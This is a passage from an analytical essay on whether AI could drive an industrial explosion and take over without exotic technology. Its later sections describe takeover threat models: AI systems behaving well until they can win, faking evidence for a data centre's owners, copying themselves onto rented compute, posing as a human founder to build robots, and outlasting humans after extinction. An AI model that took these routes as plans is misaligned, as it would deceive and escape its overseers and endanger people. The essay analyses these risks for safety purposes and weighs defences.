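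In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) takes these other needs into account. He uses the US government's input–output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. He combines them with figures on equipment and wear to calculate how fast the whole system could reproduce itself if it needed no human workers.

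Suppose an automated economy with one product owns $100 of equipment and makes $100 of goods a year. It uses up $30 of the goods as ingredients and spends $10 replacing worn-out equipment. The remaining $60 becomes new equipment, so the economy grows at a rate of 0.6 a year. If it reinvests continuously, it doubles in 0.693 ÷ 0.6 years, or about 14 months. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it makes, and more machines would be of little use without more workers to run them.

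Binder's longer technical post, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, does this for 398 industries and then adds one complication after another. These are the resulting doubling times in months, from the growth rates in the post:

| Added to the model | Plants run as now | Wartime hours | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| The cost of robots and computing | 15 | 11 | 7 |
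| More expensive mining and fuel | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Time to build and install | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| People consuming part of the output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Robots and computing make little difference to the doubling time, because they are a small part of the equipment an industrial economy needs. Construction delays also matter less than one might expect. In the wartime-hours model, if materials wait an average of two years before their building opens, the doubling time rises from 11 months to about 17.

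These speeds apply only after the economy has reorganised itself around growth. Machinery makes up 1.1% of US output now and would make up 17% in the fastest-growing version. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and about two more to double again. *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit* notes that South Korea's stock of physical capital once grew by about 13.2% a year, fast enough to double in five and a half years. South Korea had to find workers for its new factories, so its growth rate is not an upper limit for an economy that can build its workers.

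### Copper, sunlight and chips

Raw materials would slow growth more in some industries than in others. Iron and aluminium are plentiful, but copper is scarcer. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that raising the world's energy use a hundredfold with solar power would take about 20 billion tonnes of copper, three times all known and estimated deposits. They suggest extracting it from ordinary rock, which contains about 0.006% copper. Binder's post casts doubt on this because, below about 0.1%, copper atoms are mostly locked inside other minerals, and extracting them may take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Using aluminium is a better answer, since an aluminium wire with 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one carries the same current at half the weight.

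Energy is a more serious constraint. Binder estimates that building an economy four times the present size would use up most of the remaining oil. If electricity came from solar panels with four hours of battery storage, at the costs expected in 2030, the doubling time would be about 18 months, before allowing for construction delays or consumption. A reader of *The AI industrial explosion* objected that four hours is not nearly enough for reliable power, and Binder agreed. The table's allowance for expensive fuel is therefore too small for an economy that gives up fossil fuels, and two years is a better guess than one. The longer estimate is also supported by the fact that a solar panel takes roughly a year to collect the energy used to make it.

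In the same discussion, one reader thought the main bottleneck might be doubling the output of the most advanced computer chips every year. Binder answered that chips are a small share of the equipment needed, but said he had not looked into it in detail. A small industry can still be a bottleneck, though. Input–output tables measure chip-making in dollars, so they don't show that a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Lee adds that thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings keep a particular machine working, and that much of this knowledge is not in any textbook. Cotra replies that developers will have good reason to train AI on those jobs, because AI companies badly want more chips.

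### The tasks that remain

Economists worry about such bottlenecks more generally, and Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford call them weak links. A factory with a perfect design department still stops if its parts don't arrive. Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that automation helps mainly by replacing slowly improving people with rapidly improving machines, one task at a time. Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth speeds up only after the vast majority of weak links are gone, which delays the large gains.

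The resulting forecasts are far below Binder's. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) reports that Jones and Tonetti's figures include output only 4% higher by 2040, with a growth explosion perhaps detectable some time after 2100. In their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) calls even this too low and expects at least 30%. Other economists also expect people to keep working. In a March 2026 survey reported in InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*, the median forecast was that 55% of American adults would still be in the labour force in 2050 if AI advanced rapidly, compared with 62.6% in 2025.

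Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. But this use of the bottleneck formula assumes that the freed workers have the right skills and live in the right places. Lee points out that if a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of the work, somebody has to be at that mine. Binder's reply also applies only once machines can do 95% of the tasks, and Jones expects progress to that point to be slow.

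The two sides also sometimes measure different things. Economists usually forecast gross domestic product (GDP), which counts goods by their price, while Binder counts physical output. If robots made cars almost free, doubling car production would add little to GDP growth.

Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* makes the general case for expecting growth to accelerate greatly. Labour is probably the only important input that people can't readily increase by spending more, and automation would change that. But the review also argues against high confidence, because regulation, shortages of land, energy or capital, and slow automation could each hold growth back. This position seems fair, since Binder's calculation makes it hard to argue that factories are inherently too slow to multiply, but doesn't show when, or whether, machines will do all the work it assumes.

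### Who would allow it, and who would buy the output?

Binder argues that if one country refused to let robots build factories all over its territory, the growth would happen elsewhere. Other countries would then feel pressure to follow, because a two-year lead means four times the output when production doubles every year. This is a good reason to doubt that one country's rules could stop the process. But a few countries acting together might slow it for years, because a permissive state would still need chips and machine tools from abroad.

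One of Binder's readers asked why anyone would want so much growth: "who is buying a car every other day?" Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or between three and four doublings, so ordinary consumption could justify several years of very rapid growth. After that, people would need another reason to keep building, such as the arms races and grand ideological projects that other readers suggested. An AI with its own goals could keep building without customers.

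### Fruit flies and duckweed

The most extreme forecasts rely on comparisons with living things. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that fruit fly populations can double their total weight in less than a week, and that duckweed, a small floating plant, can do so in under 48 hours. They take this as evidence that industry may be able to grow as fast, not that it would. Some readers of Davidson and Hadshar thought that even a doubling time of days or weeks was too slow to be the limit, since a cheetah's top speed doesn't limit how fast a vehicle can go.

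Fruit flies and duckweed can copy themselves more easily than a factory could. Laboratory fruit flies eat food that people prepare for them. Duckweed makes its own food from sunlight and dissolved minerals, but it produces only more duckweed. An industrial economy has to produce furnaces, gears, chips and thousands of other things, and making many of them requires high temperatures or very pure materials. The biological examples are good evidence that some self-copying systems can double in days, but much weaker evidence that one made of steel and silicon could. To reach that speed, an AI would probably have to engineer living things or succeed at nanotechnology.

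### The figures for 2026

So far, official statistics show nothing like an industrial explosion. In November 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher than a year before. At that rate it would double in 33 years. The same month, the International Energy Agency projected that data centres' electricity use would double by 2030. It said that slow grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment were limiting their growth. Denain and Rivière's estimates of robot production are mixed.

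| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years |

Denain and Rivière don't trust the humanoid trend, because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity. Four-legged robots are bought for practical work in inspection and security, so their ten-month figure is a better guide to how fast demand can drive growth. Data centres are limited by supply instead. Companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on them but still have to wait for transformers and grid connections. An industrial explosion would need the same equipment, so its early years would probably involve similar delays.

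These figures don't show how fast a fully automated economy would grow. Output per hour is production divided by the hours people work, so it can't be calculated for a factory with no workers. More importantly, Jones and Binder both expect slow growth at this stage, Jones because many weak links remain and Binder because most machines still need people. Productivity growth of 2.1% fits either view. A mine, chip plant or robot factory that doubled its output without hiring anyone would be much better evidence.

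## Whether AI is dangerous without a sudden leap in physical power

Suppose only the first premise holds, so that more intelligence brings more power, but new machines need years of testing, nobody can build molecular assemblers, and factories multiply slowly. An AI could then gain physical capacity only as people do, by earning it, stealing it or persuading others to hand it over. AI agents broke into several organisations' computer systems in 2026, so software can do harm with no physical capacity of its own, but taking control of the world would require much more.

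### Three hundred million remote workers

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, argues in his Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI could defeat humanity without superintelligence or exotic technology. He assumes systems about as capable as a skilled person working from home on a computer. For the sake of argument, he also assumes that they want to overthrow humanity and that they cooperate with one another.

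Their advantage would be their numbers, because training a model takes vastly more computing than running it. Karnofsky adapts figures from an earlier forecast by Ajeya Cotra. Training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ operations, and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second:

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

If training the AI lasted a year, the same chips could afterwards run about 300 million copies of it at once. That is around 6% of the world's working-age population and more than a hundred times the number of people in the US armed forces. The copies could earn money to rent more chips.

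The result depends heavily on the inputs. If training takes 10²⁶ operations and the compute to run each copy stays the same, the calculation gives about 32,000 copies running for a year, which is the staff of one large company. The developer could run more if it owned more chips than it had used for training. A headcount also leaves out physical capacity. People would start with nearly all the world's farms, factories and weapons, while even 300 million programmers without bodies couldn't do physical work themselves.

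Karnofsky expects people to give AI power over the physical world themselves, by putting it in charge of business decisions, vehicles, robots and weapons because it is profitable. Hostile systems would mostly behave well until they thought they could win, as would-be revolutionaries do. People could stop them by switching off the servers, so the systems would first need a place to run computers and build equipment where people couldn't shut them down. Human allies could rent the property in their own names, or the systems could take over a company's data centre and fake evidence that they were still working for the company.

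Like Yudkowsky and Soares, Karnofsky doubts that rival companies' AI systems would keep one another in check, because they might side with each other against people. Much of his argument therefore depends on their cooperation. It would be very hard for the systems to set up a secret headquarters if a tenth of them reported what the rest were planning.

Keeping AI systems scarce might not be safe either. Karnofsky borrows an image from the researcher Carl Shulman and describes the computers that anyone could rent as "dry tinder everywhere". A single escaped system could rent them and fill them with copies of itself, with little competition.

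### A takeover plan without the science fiction

José Luis Ricón reached a similar conclusion in *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on his blog Nintil. He grants that stories about overnight nanotechnology put readers off, and he found them hard to reason about himself because they might run into physical limits. But he thinks it is a mistake to dismiss AI risk for that reason. To show why, he assumes no nanotechnology beyond what biology can do, no radical scientific discoveries, no intelligence explosion, and no persuasion beyond what the best human con artist could manage.

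Ricón's AI keeps its speed, memory and skill at planning. He compares it to a version of Google whose employees share thoughts instantly, remember whatever they like and think a hundred times faster. He believes such an organisation could threaten humanity given enough time. Because he is asking only what an AI could do, he assigns it the goal of making the Earth uninhabitable.

In one of his scenarios, the AI uses a stolen identity to register a company and open a bank account online. It poses as a reclusive engineer who has inherited money and wants to build robots, and it hires an assistant to go to meetings. It invents colleagues on the company's chat system to hide how few people work there. When the robots are good enough, they run the factory and build more robots.

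Each step resembles something that people have already done, so the story is much easier to believe than one about a beaker of proteins, but it is also much slower. Ricón expects that somebody would eventually notice a factory full of human-level robots, and he doubts that an AI could develop good robots without trial and error and experts on site. He concludes that an AI without nanotechnology needs either human cooperation or many general-purpose robots.

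Defenders have several places to intervene. Ricón argues that because large models run only on powerful computers, good security at a handful of cloud companies would protect most of the computing power an escaped AI could use. Shulman, who commented on a draft, warned that an intruder might use a large part of a data centre without its owners noticing.

Ricón also suspects that making society more resilient may be easier than making AI systems safe. Another reviewer, Ivan Vendrov, compared this to addressing the risks of self-driving cars by building taller roadside barriers. Ricón accepts that fixing the car is usually cheaper. But barriers also protect people from cars whose makers didn't fix them, and an AI developer can't count on every other developer to be careful.

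### Losing control without an enemy

Karnofsky and Ricón both assume that AI systems set out to defeat people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose control of their future even if no AI ever plotted against them, because companies, governments and individuals would each have good reasons to let machines take over one more task.

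Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think these institutions' dependence on people to function matters more, though it is less visible. For over a century, about 60% of US national output has gone to pay for labour, and consumers now account for roughly 70% of spending. A state that needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has to keep them fairly healthy, educated and willing. States that live on oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

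If machines became better and cheaper at most work, a company that kept its human staff would lose business to one that didn't. Governments would feel similar pressure from rival states. They could tax the AI companies and share out the money, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Human soldiers also sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and an automated army would remove that safeguard.

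The loss might be relative or absolute. Suppose people's total income grew by 2% a year while an increasingly automated economy grew by 20%. After twenty years, people would be almost 50% richer, but their share of the economy would have fallen from 100% to about 4%. They might not mind until they wanted something that whoever or whatever controlled the other 96% opposed. The loss would be absolute if automated businesses outbid people for land and energy until many people couldn't afford to live.

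One reader of *Gradual Disempowerment* on LessWrong objected that AI-run companies would still belong to human shareholders, who would receive most of the surplus. Kulveit and colleagues, who wrote the paper, doubt that ownership would be enough to protect people, and cite the English landowners who lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution. But many of those families stayed rich for generations, so although the example is good evidence that owners can lose influence, it doesn't give much reason to think they would starve.

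Other critics think the problem would be manageable if every AI reliably did what its owner wanted, because people could ask their AI systems where events were heading and what to do about it. That would help, but it might not be enough, because a manager who knew where competition was leading could still go bankrupt by refusing to automate. The owners would also have to agree on limits and enforce them.

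Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people would resist. He argues that gradual scenarios include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but almost none that counteracts it, such as organised opposition. This is a fair criticism of any forecast of smooth decline. It is only partly reassuring, because Jedlička also thinks that fear of advanced AI could cause serious conflict before the technology arrives, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can ruin a sound bank.

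Physical work gives people more bargaining power than Kulveit and colleagues allow for. They concentrate on AI replacing human thought, but miners and power-station workers could still strike even if AI did all office work. A shortage of capable robots would therefore preserve some human influence, as well as delay an industrial explosion. Once robots could do those jobs too, the pressure on culture might change. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a sympathetic critique, agrees with Kulveit and colleagues that cultures have so far had to keep people productive, and therefore alive, and that this constraint would disappear.

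### Who would keep the power on?

Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, at first spares people because it needs them to keep its data centres running, and any AI that relied on today's infrastructure would have the same reason to spare them. In a debate with Lee over how long this dependence will last, Cotra guessed that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, though no one has made a careful count. The American energy industry alone employed about 8.5 million people in 2024, according to Fortune's *America's energy sector needs 500,000 more workers by 2030 thanks to AI* (2026), but most of their work has little to do with AI. An AI could not quietly replace tens of millions of workers, and those workers could refuse to serve it.

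Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, came to a similar view after his team tried to work out how an AI could cause human extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he notes that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. An AI would have to hunt down the survivors after society had collapsed. Vermeer's team concluded that it would need all of the following:

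- the goal of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep running without people

The team judged this very hard but not impossible. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI would be in no hurry, because people who had lost control would probably never regain it. This is a good answer if the loss of control is permanent, since an AI that nobody could remove could spend a century learning to survive without people.

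AI could also rule people while it still needed them. In a January 2026 post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes a "self-sufficient" AI population as one that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. AI systems would have to reach that point before killing everyone, but she thinks they might take over the world earlier and keep people to do physical tasks.

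Many rulers have depended on the people they ruled. Around 1900, about a thousand senior officials, nearly all British, administered more than 200 million people in India with the help of Indian soldiers, clerks and taxpayers. Indians could exploit this dependence only by acting together, and mass refusal to cooperate helped to end British rule only after decades of organising.

The leverage would also shrink as machines improved. In the debate, Cotra said that once AI systems needed only hundreds or thousands of people, volunteers or people coerced into helping could be enough. Lee thought it would take far more people, but he accepted that an AI could in theory run a society by instructing people through earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace them. He hoped people wouldn't put up with it.

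### One chip, one solar panel and two robots

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives two replies to the claim that killing everyone would be suicide for an AI. In the first, from *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he accepts that an AI would initially need people, but argues that it could manoeuvre itself into power, wait a few decades while the world built more chips and robots, and attack only when it no longer needed them.

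His second reply is that an AI could kill everyone after very little preparation and then rebuild. He expects a future kind of AI that works more like a brain than today's language models do, and that could match a person while running on something like a single gaming graphics chip. If so, there may already be enough chips to run hundreds of millions of them.

A reader argued in the comments that this underestimates logistics, because without people the electricity grid would fail within days and the robots would break down within weeks or months. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which everyone dies at once, leaving a brilliant AI on one chip, with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. Solar panels can work for 30 years, and Byrnes thinks that carefully kept chips could last for decades. The robots would collect more panels and chips from empty houses and data centres,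 and build new robots out of scavenged parts. The AI would eventually have to make its own chips, but with no competitors, it could use slow, simple machines that no company would buy today.

The reader had overlooked the solar panel, and agreed that an AI in that position could rebuild, though slowly and with difficulty. The reader may have conceded too much, since robots wear out and nobody has shown that they can build and repair one another from scrap. Many robots and stores of spare parts would improve the AI's chances, but it would have to prepare them while people were still around to notice.

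Byrnes's thought experiment assumes an AI that needs very little hardware. An AI that needed a large data centre would have far more to repair before its power ran out. Even so, the thought experiment shows that an AI wouldn't have to replace the whole modern economy to survive alone. It would need only enough equipment to keep a small population of machines growing.

The reader argued more broadly that delay is valuable even if it doesn't prevent a takeover. An AI that can't leave its data centre has to work where its developers can watch it, and one failed takeover attempt could get it shut down. Researchers could use the extra years to make later systems more trustworthy. Another participant doubted that an AI would need to attack at all, because people would build robot mines and factories for it in return for wealth, leisure and better medicine, which would end its dependence on them.

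### Warning and the will to act

The main routes to a takeover differ in how visible they are and how many people would have to take part.

| | Sudden nanotechnology | Fast industrial growth | Gradual handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must be true | All five premises | Robots can do nearly all physical work, and factories can double in a year or two | Machines beat people at most work, and competition rewards those who use them |
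| Warning | Days or weeks, perhaps none | Years, with mines, factories and power lines in plain view | Probably decades, but without an obvious moment to act |
| Who must cooperate | A helper and a few suppliers, who needn't know the purpose | Investors, governments and, at first, millions of workers | Almost everyone, for ordinary reasons |
| What could stop it | Chemistry that doesn't work, or checks on orders and laboratories; very little after release | Limits on chips, power and machine tools, and control of the off switch | Laws that keep people in charge of key decisions, strikes and international agreements |

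Karnofsky's and Ricón's scenarios combine the last two columns, with a hostile AI hidden among the useful ones. The AI could wait for people to hand over the offices first and build the robots later.

A route that gives more warning isn't necessarily easier to stop. Almost anyone who understood the beaker plan would refuse to help, so exposing it might be enough to stop it. But a gradual handover could take place in public over thirty years while each participant profited from the next step. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because a country that adopted them alone would fall behind those that didn't.

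Measuring the change could at least make it harder to ignore. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of national output AI produces and the fraction of major corporate decisions it makes. Cotra wants someone to map the whole chain that keeps AI running, from mines to power stations, work out how many people it needs, and track that number as it falls.
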